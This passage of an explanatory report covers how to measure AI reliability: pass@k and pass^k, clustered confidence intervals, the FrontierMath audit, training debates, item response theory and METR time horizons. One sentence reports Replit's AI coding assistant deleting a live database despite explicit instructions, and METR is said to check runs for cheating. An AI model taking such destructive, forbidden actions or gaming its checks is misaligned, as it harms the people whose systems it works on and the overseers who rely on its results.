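*FinancialAuditBench* offers a smaller but more dramatic reversal. Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, gave eleven models eight attempts at each of 45 audit workpapers, which are spreadsheets that record an auditor's checks on a company's accounts. An attempt passed only if it met every applicable item on a checklist, which had ten items on average. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored as follows:

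| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| pass^3 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| pass^4 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| pass^8 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| pass@8 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

Astra clearly leads Gemini on a single attempt but falls behind when all four of four attempts must succeed. The evidence for this reversal is weak. At pass^8, Astra's score amounts to six workpapers and Gemini's to eight, a gap that could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the scores. There is stronger evidence that the models fail in different ways. Astra had mixed results on 28 workpapers and Gemini on only 12, because Gemini never completed 25 others correctly.

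These results also depend on reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much computation a model uses before it answers. Huang and colleagues ran Astra at medium effort. In a separate comparison, its average rose from 24% at the lowest effort to 71% at the highest. The kind of workpaper mattered even more. Averaged over all eleven models, the success rate was 94.5% for checking that a list of accounting entries was complete and 4.2% for accounts receivable, the money that customers owe.

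Reliability can improve without any change to the model. Hamdi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 five attempts at each of 17 engineering programming problems, in a simple set-up that let it run and revise its code. It scored 96.5% on pass@3 and 77.1% on pass^3. In an exploratory set-up with separate agents for writing and testing the code, pass@3 rose slightly, to 97.6%, while pass^3 rose to 88.8%. The gain in pass^3 is equivalent to about two of the 17 problems, but it fits Hamdi and colleagues' finding that agents often submitted wrong code because their own tests were too weak to catch the mistakes.

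### Confidence intervals

All these figures are estimates, and evaluators usually express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If the whole test were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

The right width depends on what the company wants to know. If it cares only about the 100 bugs in its set, the only error comes from luck in individual attempts, which enough repetition will remove. If it wants to predict how the system will do on other bugs of the same kind, it must also allow for luck in which bugs it collected, and running the same 100 again won't reduce that error.

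Milletarì and Kundu combine the two sources of error in one formula:

variance of the average = (τ² + w/n) / M

M is the number of instances and n the number of attempts at each. The variance of the true success rates across instances is τ², and w is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt. The margin of a 95% interval is about 1.96 times the square root of the result. For the bug-fixing system, τ² is about 0.095 and w about 0.139. If the bugs are a random sample from a larger stock, the company could expect these margins:

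| Test plan | Total attempts | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bugs, 1 attempt each | 100 | ±9.5 points |
| 100 bugs, 10 attempts each | 1,000 | ±6.5 points |
| 100 bugs, 100 attempts each | 10,000 | ±6.1 points |
| 1,000 bugs, 1 attempt each | 1,000 | ±3.0 points |

Trying new bugs improves a prediction of the average success rate far more than repeating attempts at old ones. But a single attempt per bug gives no information about pass^10, or about whether the system fails on the same bugs each time. The unbiased estimator of pass^10 requires at least ten attempts per bug, so testers with a fixed budget have to choose between measuring the average precisely and measuring the system's consistency.

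A common mistake is to treat every attempt as if it were at a new instance. Attempts at the same instance tend to have similar results, so statisticians call them a cluster. If the company tested 100 bugs ten times each and ignored the clusters, it would report a margin of ±3.0 points instead of ±6.5. Milletarì and Kundu simulated a test with 20 instances and 20 attempts at each. The standard error, which is about half the margin of a 95% interval, was 7.3 points when they grouped the attempts by instance and 2.5 points when they pooled them all.

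Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, handles the clusters correctly and gets wide intervals. He gave four models eight attempts at each of 25 banking assignments that involve no further conversation with the user, and at each of 25 others in which a simulated employee supplies information and changes instructions. The best model on the first set, GPT-6.1 Sol, succeeded in 110 of 200 attempts, or 55.0%. To find the interval, Rupawalla drew 25 assignments at random from the 25, with repeats allowed, kept all eight attempts for each one drawn, and recalculated the average. He did this 20,000 times, and the middle 95% of these averages ran from 39.5% to 70.0%. Treating the 200 attempts as unrelated would have given roughly 48% to 62%.

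By contrast, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, computed their intervals from individual attempts. They gave systems three attempts at each of 284 programming tasks, and report 43.5% ± 3.3 points for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 passed 29.2% of the tasks all three times, compared with the roughly 8% expected if every task had the average success rate, so attempts at the same task clearly tended to have the same result. The 43.5% and 29.2% figures imply that an interval for similar tasks in general should be about ±4.5 to ±5.2 points. With either calculation, GPT-5.4's lead of 1.6 points over Claude Opus 4.7 is too small to settle which is better.

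The usual formulas become doubtful with very few instances. The central limit theorem justifies the figure of 1.96, but Milletarì and Kundu cite a position paper by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), who advise in its title against using the theorem with fewer than a few hundred data points. The instances may also form clusters. The 45 workpapers in *FinancialAuditBench* come from six invented companies and eight kinds of workpaper, so a model that handles accounts receivable incorrectly is likely to fail on that workpaper for every company. The benchmark therefore probably contains less independent evidence than 45 unrelated workpapers would.

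A perfect record on one instance is also weaker evidence of reliability than it appears. A system with a true success rate of 69% would succeed eight times out of eight about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 86% would succeed 20 times out of 20 about as often. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero for a perfect record, which is plainly too small. The same caution applies to a record with no successes.

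### What independence assumes

The formulas for pass@k and pass^k assume that every attempt at an instance has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Rupawalla states that, for his results, the attempts must be independent and the set-up must stay fixed for the share of successful groups among eight recorded attempts to estimate the chance that k new attempts would all succeed.

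Suppose the bug-fixing system depends on an outside service that is down on three days out of ten, and the system fixes a certain bug whenever the service works. Its success rate over many days is 70%, so the formulas give a pass@10 of almost 100% and a pass^10 of 2.8%. But if the company makes all ten attempts on one day, they will all succeed or all fail, so the true figure for both measures is 70%. The formulas could also give wrong results if the model is updated halfway through a test, or if a database keeps changes from an earlier attempt.

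Testers can prevent some of this. Li and colleagues reset the database before each attempt and keep the attempts separate. The conversation can still vary, because another language model plays the user and may word its replies differently each time. Their results therefore measure success across different conversations about the same problem. This is closer to ordinary use than one fixed script, but it makes the cause of a failure harder to identify.

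Simulated users can also make mistakes, which may partly cause some failed attempts. Li and colleagues had two AI judges check 19,390 of the users' replies, and the judges marked 6.3% as containing a contradiction or an important unsupported claim. Two people who reviewed a sample of 60 marked replies each agreed with only about half of the judgements, so the real rate may be lower.

In everyday work, repeated attempts are rarely independent. When a first attempt fails, a programmer will usually show the system the error message or rewrite the request. The next attempt may then have a much better chance of success, or a worse one if the system keeps building on its first mistake. Neither pass@k nor pass^k describes this process, so testers who want to measure it should count the whole exchange as a single attempt.

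### Reliability beyond repeated success

A system that always succeeds on the exact instances in a test may still fail when a customer words the request differently. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should assess several aspects of reliability separately, as engineers do in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It proposes twelve measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

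Consistency covers whether a system gets the same result each time, takes similar steps to reach it, and uses similar amounts of time and money. To score the results on one instance, Rabanser and colleagues divide the variance of the outcomes by p(1 − p) and subtract the ratio from 1. Under the formula in the February 2026 version of their paper, an instance scores 1 if all attempts agree. If they don't, the ratio is slightly more than 1 for a large number of attempts, so the score is just below zero regardless of how many failed. A system that fails one attempt in five therefore scores the same as one that fails two in five over the same number of attempts.

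System A would be perfectly consistent by this measure, and so would a system that failed every time. Rabanser and colleagues want to separate consistency from capability because they think a less capable system can still be reliable within its limits. A company can give people the work that a system always gets wrong, but it can't easily do so when the failures are unpredictable. Because a system can be consistent without succeeding, a high consistency score is no use to a buyer who doesn't also know the success rate. By contrast, a system scores well on pass^k only if it succeeds consistently.

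Robustness is how much of its success rate a system keeps when conditions change. The tester divides the new rate by the original one and caps the result at 1. If the bug-fixing system fell from 70% to 63% on ordinary bugs when the company rephrased the bug reports, its score would be 0.9. In other tests, a tool fails or returns rearranged data. These tests cover ordinary variations and faults, not deliberate attacks.

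Predictability is how well a system's stated confidence helps people anticipate its failures. When a system reports 80% confidence, it should succeed about 80% of the time, and it should usually report more confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. A system that always reported 50% confidence could meet the first standard if half its attempts succeeded, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which attempts to check. Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" in a narrow sense, for the harm that failures cause. They mention Replit's AI coding assistant, which deleted a live database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions. A success rate would count that as one failure, the same as a badly formatted answer.

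Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models on two benchmarks and found that accuracy had risen steadily over 18 months of releases, while overall reliability had improved only modestly. Their combined reliability score depends on how they define and weight its parts, and the study predates models such as GPT-6 Astra.

Thinkingbox gives some evidence about the consistency of newer models. All 20 of GPT-5.2's attempts had the same outcome, whether success or failure, on 24% of instances, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 75% for GPT-6 Astra. Their average success rates were 46.3%, 65.4% and 58.3% respectively. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, accuracy rose more than consistency, much as Rabanser and colleagues found. Astra was then far more consistent than GPT-5.4, although its average success rate was lower. This supports their view that accuracy and consistency can change separately, but it counts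 against any general rule that consistency must lag behind. The evidence comes from one benchmark at one setting, and does not show whether Astra is better at handling a faulty tool or recognising its own mistakes.

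## Does one success in many attempts show that a system can do a task?

A system with a poor pass^k may still have done something remarkable once, and people mostly hear about the remarkable successes. For example, a developer announces that its model has proved an open conjecture, or a programmer posts the one fix that worked. One such success makes "it can do this" true on the existence reading, but it gives little reason to expect another, as with the single bull's-eye hit by Kenny's darts player.

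### Successes that luck can't explain

One bullseye is weak evidence of skill because even a randomly thrown dart sometimes hits the bull. Some answers are far harder to guess by chance. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose answers are typically large whole numbers or complicated exact expressions. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the answer to one public problem, in its original wording, is 281,718,171,540. A program that picked twelve-digit numbers at random would need about 900 billion attempts on average to produce it. A model that gives this answer has almost certainly worked it out or found it somewhere.

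A success of this kind also suggests what later systems will do. Epoch AI (2025), in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, argued that if today's models can sometimes produce the right ideas for a problem, tomorrow's are more likely to solve it reliably. Results on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, fit this argument. Before GPT-5.2 Pro was tested, other models had between them solved 13 of the 48 private problems at least once. GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 11 of those 13, but only 4 of the other 35 (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). The earlier successes predicted the later ones, though they need not have caused them, since the 13 problems were presumably easier.

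In 2019, the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson published a conjecture they could not prove. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price were the first to get a solution, using GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models then solved the problem at least some of the time in a standard set-up, so the success didn't depend on one model or one lucky conversation.

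### Guesses and shortcuts

The answers to many tests are easy to guess. If every question has four options, random guessing succeeds on 25% of attempts. With ten attempts at each question, someone who knew nothing would choose the right option at least once on 94% of the questions (1 − 0.75^10), and so would score a pass@10 of 94%. The same guesser would get all ten attempts right on only about one question in a million.

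Guessing can also succeed on questions that aren't multiple choice. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition that AI developers often use as a test, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A system that guessed at random 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of getting a given question right at least once.

A tester can roughly estimate how many successes are due to luck by multiplying the chance of a lucky answer by the total number of attempts. A system that runs 32 times on each of 290 problems makes 9,280 attempts. If one attempt in a million succeeds by luck, the tester should expect about 0.01 lucky successes in the whole experiment, compared with about nine if one in a thousand does.

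Language models rarely guess at random, so the chance that a guess is correct is hard to estimate. A model can work out a few small cases, notice a pattern and assume that it continues. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reported that when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, models had solved only three of its problems, and had relied on correct assumptions that they had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, who wrote two Tier 4 problems that GPT-5.2 Pro and earlier models solved, told Epoch AI that the solutions were valid but used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. These successes show that a model can find the answer, but they are weaker evidence that it can do the mathematics the problem was meant to require.

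A model may also find the answer in someone else's work. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a Tier 4 problem that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first to solve, apparently because it had found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Memorisation is also worth checking for, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has many of the problems and solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions OpenAI didn't. On Tier 4, where Epoch AI had withheld some problems as well as some solutions, the figures were 25% and 55% respectively. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

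### Recognising the correct answer

Even a genuine success is of little use if nobody can tell it from the failures. A verifier is anything that distinguishes correct outputs from wrong ones, such as a set of tests, a proof checker or a person.

Suppose that 1% of a system's outputs are correct, and that the verifier accepts every correct output but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, it would accept all 100 correct ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 100 of the 595 accepted outputs, or about 17%, would be correct.

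More attempts don't solve the problem. The system has a 63% chance of producing at least one correct output in 100 attempts (its pass@100), but the first output that the verifier accepts will still be wrong about five times in six.

The same verifier would work well for a better system, as the figures for the bug-fixing example show:

| Outputs | Share that are correct | Share of accepted outputs that are correct |
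|---|---|---|
| Fixes for easy bugs | 98% | 99.9% |
| Fixes for ordinary bugs | 70% | 97.9% |
| Fixes for hard bugs | 5% | 51.3% |
| The 1% system | 1% | 16.8% |

So verifiers tend to matter most where successes are rarest. For 90% of the 1% system's accepted outputs to be correct, the verifier could accept no more than about one in every 900 wrong outputs. A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first, but rerunning the same incomplete tests will miss the same faults.

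In *Large Language Monkeys*, an early study of repeated attempts, Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that the share of problems a model solved at least once kept rising with more attempts, often roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their number. But on tasks without an automatic check, the usual ways of choosing one answer, such as taking the most common, stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

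Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, is close to a perfect verifier for mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses it to test AI systems on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The main remaining risk is that someone translates a problem into Lean incorrectly, so that the system proves something else. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Astra's success rate is very low, but a proof only has to be found once.

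Recognising a correct answer takes more work without a formal proof. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, brought together thirty experts for two days to grade five systems' answers to ten problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, and ProofCouncil, a more elaborate system built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. An entrant based on the open model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000, and every solution it submitted contained major errors that the experts had to find. First Proof also gave negative marks for wrong answers, so submitting nothing scored better than submitting one.

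### How much of FrontierMath was within reach?

If the share of problems solved at least once really did grow with the logarithm of the number of attempts, it would eventually approach 100%. Epoch AI tested this in October 2025 by running GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. As Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes them, these range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student. GPT-5 could run code and had ten times the usual limit on the amount of text. The results were:

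| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Share of the 290 | Gain from doubling the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each doubling of the number of attempts added about one point less than the previous doubling, whereas a logarithmic trend would have added the same amount each time. Epoch AI expected another doubling to add about half a point and guessed that the total would level off below 50%. It had intended to use GPT-5's high reasoning setting, but a software fault caused the runs to use the medium one. It thought this made little difference, since the high setting had scored 27% and the medium setting 25% under its usual limits.

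As a check, Epoch AI chose ten problems at random from the 125 that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 on each another 100 times. It solved none of them. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5 would have solved most of the 125 with 100 more attempts at each, but ten is a small sample. Even if GPT-5 would have solved 31 of them, a random sample of ten would have included none of those 31 about 5% of the time.

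A run of failures does not show that the success rate is zero. After 132 failures in 132 attempts, a true success rate of up to about 2.2% is still plausible. Epoch AI gave the example of a ten-step problem that it would count as "within reach" even though GPT-5 gets each step right half the time. GPT-5 would solve the whole problem about once in 1,024 attempts, and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once.

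It then added every other run it had on record, including runs by o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and ChatGPT Agent. Together, the 127 runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 that no other system did, probably because it was the only system that could search the web. GPT-5's 32 runs added only one problem to the total, so using a different tool raised the total far more than repeating runs did.

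Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time could solve at most roughly 70% of the benchmark. This estimate included about seven percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and about six for further runs of the other models. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems but allowed for errors in 10%, which left 20% of the benchmark "likely out of reach". The seven points extend a visible trend, but Epoch AI says the six are an assumption it made to reach a final figure.

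### The audit

The 10% figure turned out to be the least reliable. While testing its own models, OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than it had expected, according to 量子位. Epoch AI then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspect problems and asked mathematicians to review those problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid.

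The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected and 5 removed problems in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. Together these make up 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. In Tiers 1–3 alone, the share is 43%, more than the 30% that had seemed beyond the models. Models may have solved some of the faulty problems, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other. But the estimate that 20% was out of reach no longer has a basis, because many apparent failures may have been due to errors in the questions or answer key.

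The check with 100 extra attempts has the same weakness. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, about three of the ten were probably impossible to get right, because no number of attempts would have produced an answer that matched a wrong key. The number may be higher, since faulty problems are more likely to remain unsolved.

Correct answers have sometimes been scored as failures. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in the program that graded one Tier 4 problem. Five models, including GPT-5 Pro, had answered correctly and received no credit. Several models had also given the answer 281,718,171,540 to the public problem with the faulty wording. That answer was correct for the problem as printed, but Epoch AI had marked it wrong.

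Scores on Tiers 1–3 have since risen well past the estimated ceiling. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the old version, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 87% on Tiers 1–3, as The Decoder reported in *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The 2025 estimate concerned that year's models, so these later scores don't refute it. Corrections to the benchmark also raised scores across the board while leaving the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts.

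Epoch AI said in 2025 that higher scores would show greater reliability if models gained mainly on the 165 problems that some model had already solved, and greater capability if they gained on the others. The corrected Tiers 1–3 have 285 private problems, so a score of 87% means about 248 were solved. At least 80 of those must be problems that no recorded run had solved by October 2025. That would be strong evidence of greater capability, but Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the meantime, and in principle those could include all 80.

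A comparison on a single version of a test avoids this difficulty. SRE-Bench asks models to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7% of the tasks within four attempts, and that Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt. At least 19 points of Astra's score must come from tasks that the older model had failed four times. OpenAI produced these figures itself, and four attempts are few, but anyone who had judged Astra by the tasks Sol had ever solved would clearly have underestimated it.

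Progress was fastest on Tier 4. In October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but it solved only four problems both times. Models had by then solved nine of the 48 problems in total. That total rose to 17 after GPT-5.2 Pro and 20 after GPT-5.4. Epoch AI had written that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades, but by September 2026 AI had solved all 43 that remained after the audit. 量子位 explains that this total combines the successes of different models at different times. Astra itself scored 97.6%, and it was the first to solve the last remaining problem. Pantone, who had also written that problem, said that earlier models always looked for numerical shortcuts and that Astra's solution was close to his own.

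### Can training add abilities?

Epoch AI's forecast assumed that training turns rare successes into regular ones. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can do more than that. In this method, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes outputs like the successful ones more likely.

Yue and colleagues (2025) asked whether this kind of training takes a model beyond what it could already do. Their trained models did better than the originals with a few attempts per problem but worse with many, which suggested that training had made the models solve some problems more reliably and stop solving others. Suppose, for example, that the original model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 5% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. The average success rate rises from 27.5% to 45%, but pass@100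 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. There is also a theoretical reason to expect a limit, since the checker has nothing to reward if a model never produces a correct solution to a problem.

Wen and colleagues (2025) replied that counting correct answers alone overstates what the original model can do, because over many attempts it will reach some of them by faulty reasoning. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and on that measure the trained model kept its advantage even with many attempts. This is a good objection when answers are short enough to guess. But their measure requires checking the reasoning, and they used another language model to do this, which can also make mistakes.

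A more recent paper, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), supports the view that training can add abilities, and offers an explanation. The researchers trained small models on single operations in four invented systems of algebra, then tested them on expressions that combined two to five operations and had not appeared in training. They counted a problem as beyond a model if it failed all 128 attempts, and as within its ability if it succeeded at least one time in eight. After training, 22.6% of the problems that had been beyond the models were within their ability, with an average success rate of about 60%.

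Wang and colleagues explain this by how errors multiply across steps. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time completes all five only 0.24% of the time. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model completes all five 17% of the time. The training rewards only single steps, which the model can already do sometimes, so it doesn't depend on the model solving the full problem by luck.

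But a model with a 0.24% success rate has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row and a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Wang and colleagues would usually say that such a model lacked the ability and gained it through training. Someone who ran it 1,000 times would probably say that it had the ability all along. Much of the dispute is therefore about how high a success rate must be before we say a model "can" do a task. A rate above zero is not enough, because UNIFORM, Harding and Sharadin's program that writes at random, would then be able to do everything.

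The experiment used artificial problems and models of at most 12 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how much training adds to the abilities of the largest models. It does show that a model that has never succeeded at a task may still learn it through training if it can already do the separate steps some of the time. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models in the study worse at some single operations they had previously done well, so a later version of a model may fail at a task that an earlier version could do.

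### When one success supports "can"

A single success supports the claim that a system can do a task only if luck is a poor explanation for it. To judge this, readers need to know how many attempts the system made at every problem, including those it failed to solve, and announcements often leave this out. Someone must also be able to recognise a correct output without already knowing the answer, using a verifier that accepts wrong outputs much less often than the system produces correct ones. Finally, the system must have done the kind of work the claim describes. If its solution relies on an old preprint, that supports the claim that it can find the answer, which may be all the user needs, but not that it can work the answer out from first principles.

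If these conditions hold, it is fair to say that the system can sometimes do this instance in this set-up. But one success is weak evidence of how often it can. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any success rate from 2.5% to 100%. One success in 100 attempts narrows that range to between about 0.03% and 5.4%.

Whether a low success rate is useful depends on how much time and money it takes to try again and check the results. Suppose the bug-fixing company has a hard bug that the system fixes in 5% of attempts. The company needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one correct fix. If a complete set of automatic tests can check all 59 overnight, the system can in practice fix that bug. If an engineer has to read all 59, it may be cheaper for the engineer to fix the bug.

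## How can the difficulty of a task be built into the claim?

The bug-fixing system's success rates of 98% on easy bugs, 70% on ordinary ones and 5% on hard ones are more useful than its average. But another company couldn't use them if it had a different idea of what makes a bug hard. Evaluators can avoid this problem by placing every instance on a stated scale of difficulty and reporting how the success rate changes along it.

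Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a guide from an AI security company, describes a simple way to build difficulty into a claim. The tester groups task instances by difficulty, runs the system several times on each instance and plots the success rate at each difficulty level. The curve usually starts near 100%, drops through a middle zone and ends near zero. If a decision requires a single figure, the tester chooses a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and finds the difficulty at which the curve crosses it. Irregular accepts that this loses information. Two systems can cross 10% at the same difficulty when one's success rate drops suddenly just before that point and the other's declines slowly from the start.

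### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams and aptitude tests, gives the curve a definite shape. In its simplest form, the chance of success depends only on the gap between a system's ability, θ, and an instance's difficulty, b:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

This is the logistic function, and e is about 2.718. A system succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 27% of the time when it is one unit lower.

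The zero point is arbitrary, so the company can set its own system's ability at 0. The three success rates then imply difficulties of −3.9 for the easy bugs, −0.8 for the ordinary ones and 2.9 for the hard ones. A system with an ability of 1 should fix 99% of the easy bugs, 86% of the ordinary ones and 13% of the hard ones. This improvement adds about one percentage point on easy bugs and 16 on ordinary ones, so a test of easy bugs would barely detect it.

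The formula assumes that one number can describe a system's ability and one number an instance's difficulty, so the same instances should be hardest for every system, and a system with greater ability should have a better chance on every instance. Real systems don't follow this pattern exactly. The Thinkingbox model that improved on average after further training apparently got worse on some instances, which the formula could only explain as chance. The formula also assumes that, once the ability and difficulty are known, success on one instance gives no further information about success on another. Some versions add a number for how sharply each instance separates strong systems from weak ones, but they usually still use a single number for ability.

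Testers normally estimate the difficulties from the results of many systems. An instance counts as hard because those systems failed on it, so its difficulty may change when testers add newer systems to the data. The ADeLe Team, who have developed an alternative, raise this objection to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies item response theory to models' scores on many benchmarks. The method is still useful for comparing systems that took different tests, but it can't predict how a system will do on a new kind of bug until someone has tested systems on bugs of that kind.

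### Four scales of difficulty

A scale that doesn't depend on AI results avoids this circularity. The simplest is an expert's rating. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, rates competition problems on a scale where 5 is very easy for a contestant and 50 is "brutal". Such ratings are easy to produce, but they are one person's judgement.

A tester can instead measure difficulty by the share of people who solve an instance. According to Epoch AI (2025), most contestants at the 2024 Olympiad solved problems 1 and 4, about a third got full marks on problems 2 and 5, and very few solved 3 or 6. These shares depend on who took part and how they divided their time. Contestants know that the last problem each day is usually the hardest, so they may spend their time on the others.

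The time a skilled person needs for a task is easier to interpret than either of the other measures, and it applies to many kinds of work. But it is expensive to measure, and it doesn't distinguish an hour of tedious work from an hour of hard thought.

ADeLe, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, divides difficulty into 18 scales, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of various sciences. Each scale has a written guide to how much of that ability an instance demands. A question might demand little reasoning but specialist knowledge of chemistry. The researchers then plot each model's success rate against the demand level on every scale. The ADeLe Team conclude that AI can reason "only up to a point", and that the method can find that point for any given model.

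They tested whether these profiles predict success on particular instances. In pairs of one instance that a model had solved and one that it had failed, the predictor ranked the solved one as more likely to be solved 78% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Chance would give 50%. For kinds of task that the predictor had not seen, the range was 73% to 85%. This is good evidence that difficulty rated in advance can predict success, although the 15 models, which include GPT-4o and o1, are now old. One of the 18 scales, Volume, represents the time a person would need. The team found it very predictive but argue that several scales together predict better than any single one.

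All four scales measure difficulty for people, which may differ from difficulty for AI systems. Google's AlphaProof, a system that writes formal proofs, solved a 2024 Olympiad problem that Chen rated 40 but failed on one that he rated 35.

### What an Olympiad medal proves

A difficulty scale is only informative at the levels where a test has problems. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved the same five of the six Olympiad problems, just enough for a gold medal. Chen rated those five problems 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the one both models failed 50, so the test had no problems rated between 25 and 50. An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, and Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) therefore called this set unusually lopsided.

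A system that could solve every problem rated up to 25 and nothing harder would have won gold with five problems, and so would a system that could solve everything up to 45. Their scores would have been the same because the contest had no problems in between, where progress would have been most visible. Google had announced in May that Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30. AlphaProof solved only four of the six problems in 2024 and missed a gold medal, but one of those four was rated 40, harder than any the gold-medal models solved in 2025.

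Medals also depend on how the other contestants do. Gold goes to roughly the top 8%, which required four complete solutions in three of the previous ten years and five in the other seven. If a problem is difficult for teenagers but suits a computer, a system can win a medal without having the abilities people associate with a medal.

Epoch AI thought the gold medals showed an improvement in reliability. The models had a single submission and produced five proofs with no logical gaps. By comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best publicly available model, solved the problem rated 25 in the best of its four attempts and got partial marks on the two rated 15.

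This analysis relies heavily on Chen's ratings, which Epoch AI admits are subjective. Before the contest, Epoch AI had given a 5% chance that a language model would either solve problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hard ones, or find a qualitatively creative solution. Both models solved problem 3. Chen's rating of 25 makes this less surprising, and Epoch AI found that the proofs followed the obvious approach. Someone who considered problem 3 harder than Chen did could reasonably be more impressed.

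### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. A system's time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its results predicts a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it obtains the figures.

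METR starts with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. In the terms used so far, most of METR's "tasks" are single instances.

METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For some tasks METR has no reliable times, so it uses estimates or times from quality checks.

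Next, METR runs the system six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, so every doubling of task length counts as the same increase in difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is 50%) and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the formula of item response theory, with difficulty measured by how long the task takes humans. METR can therefore fit the curve for one system without first estimating task difficulties from other systems' failures.

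In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, these two points determine the whole curve. An 80% success rate means four successes for every failure, so (16/3.1)^s = 4 and the slope s is about 0.845. For a one-hour task, (1/16)^0.845 is about 0.096, so the chance of success is 1/1.096, or about 91%.

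### A constant chance of failure

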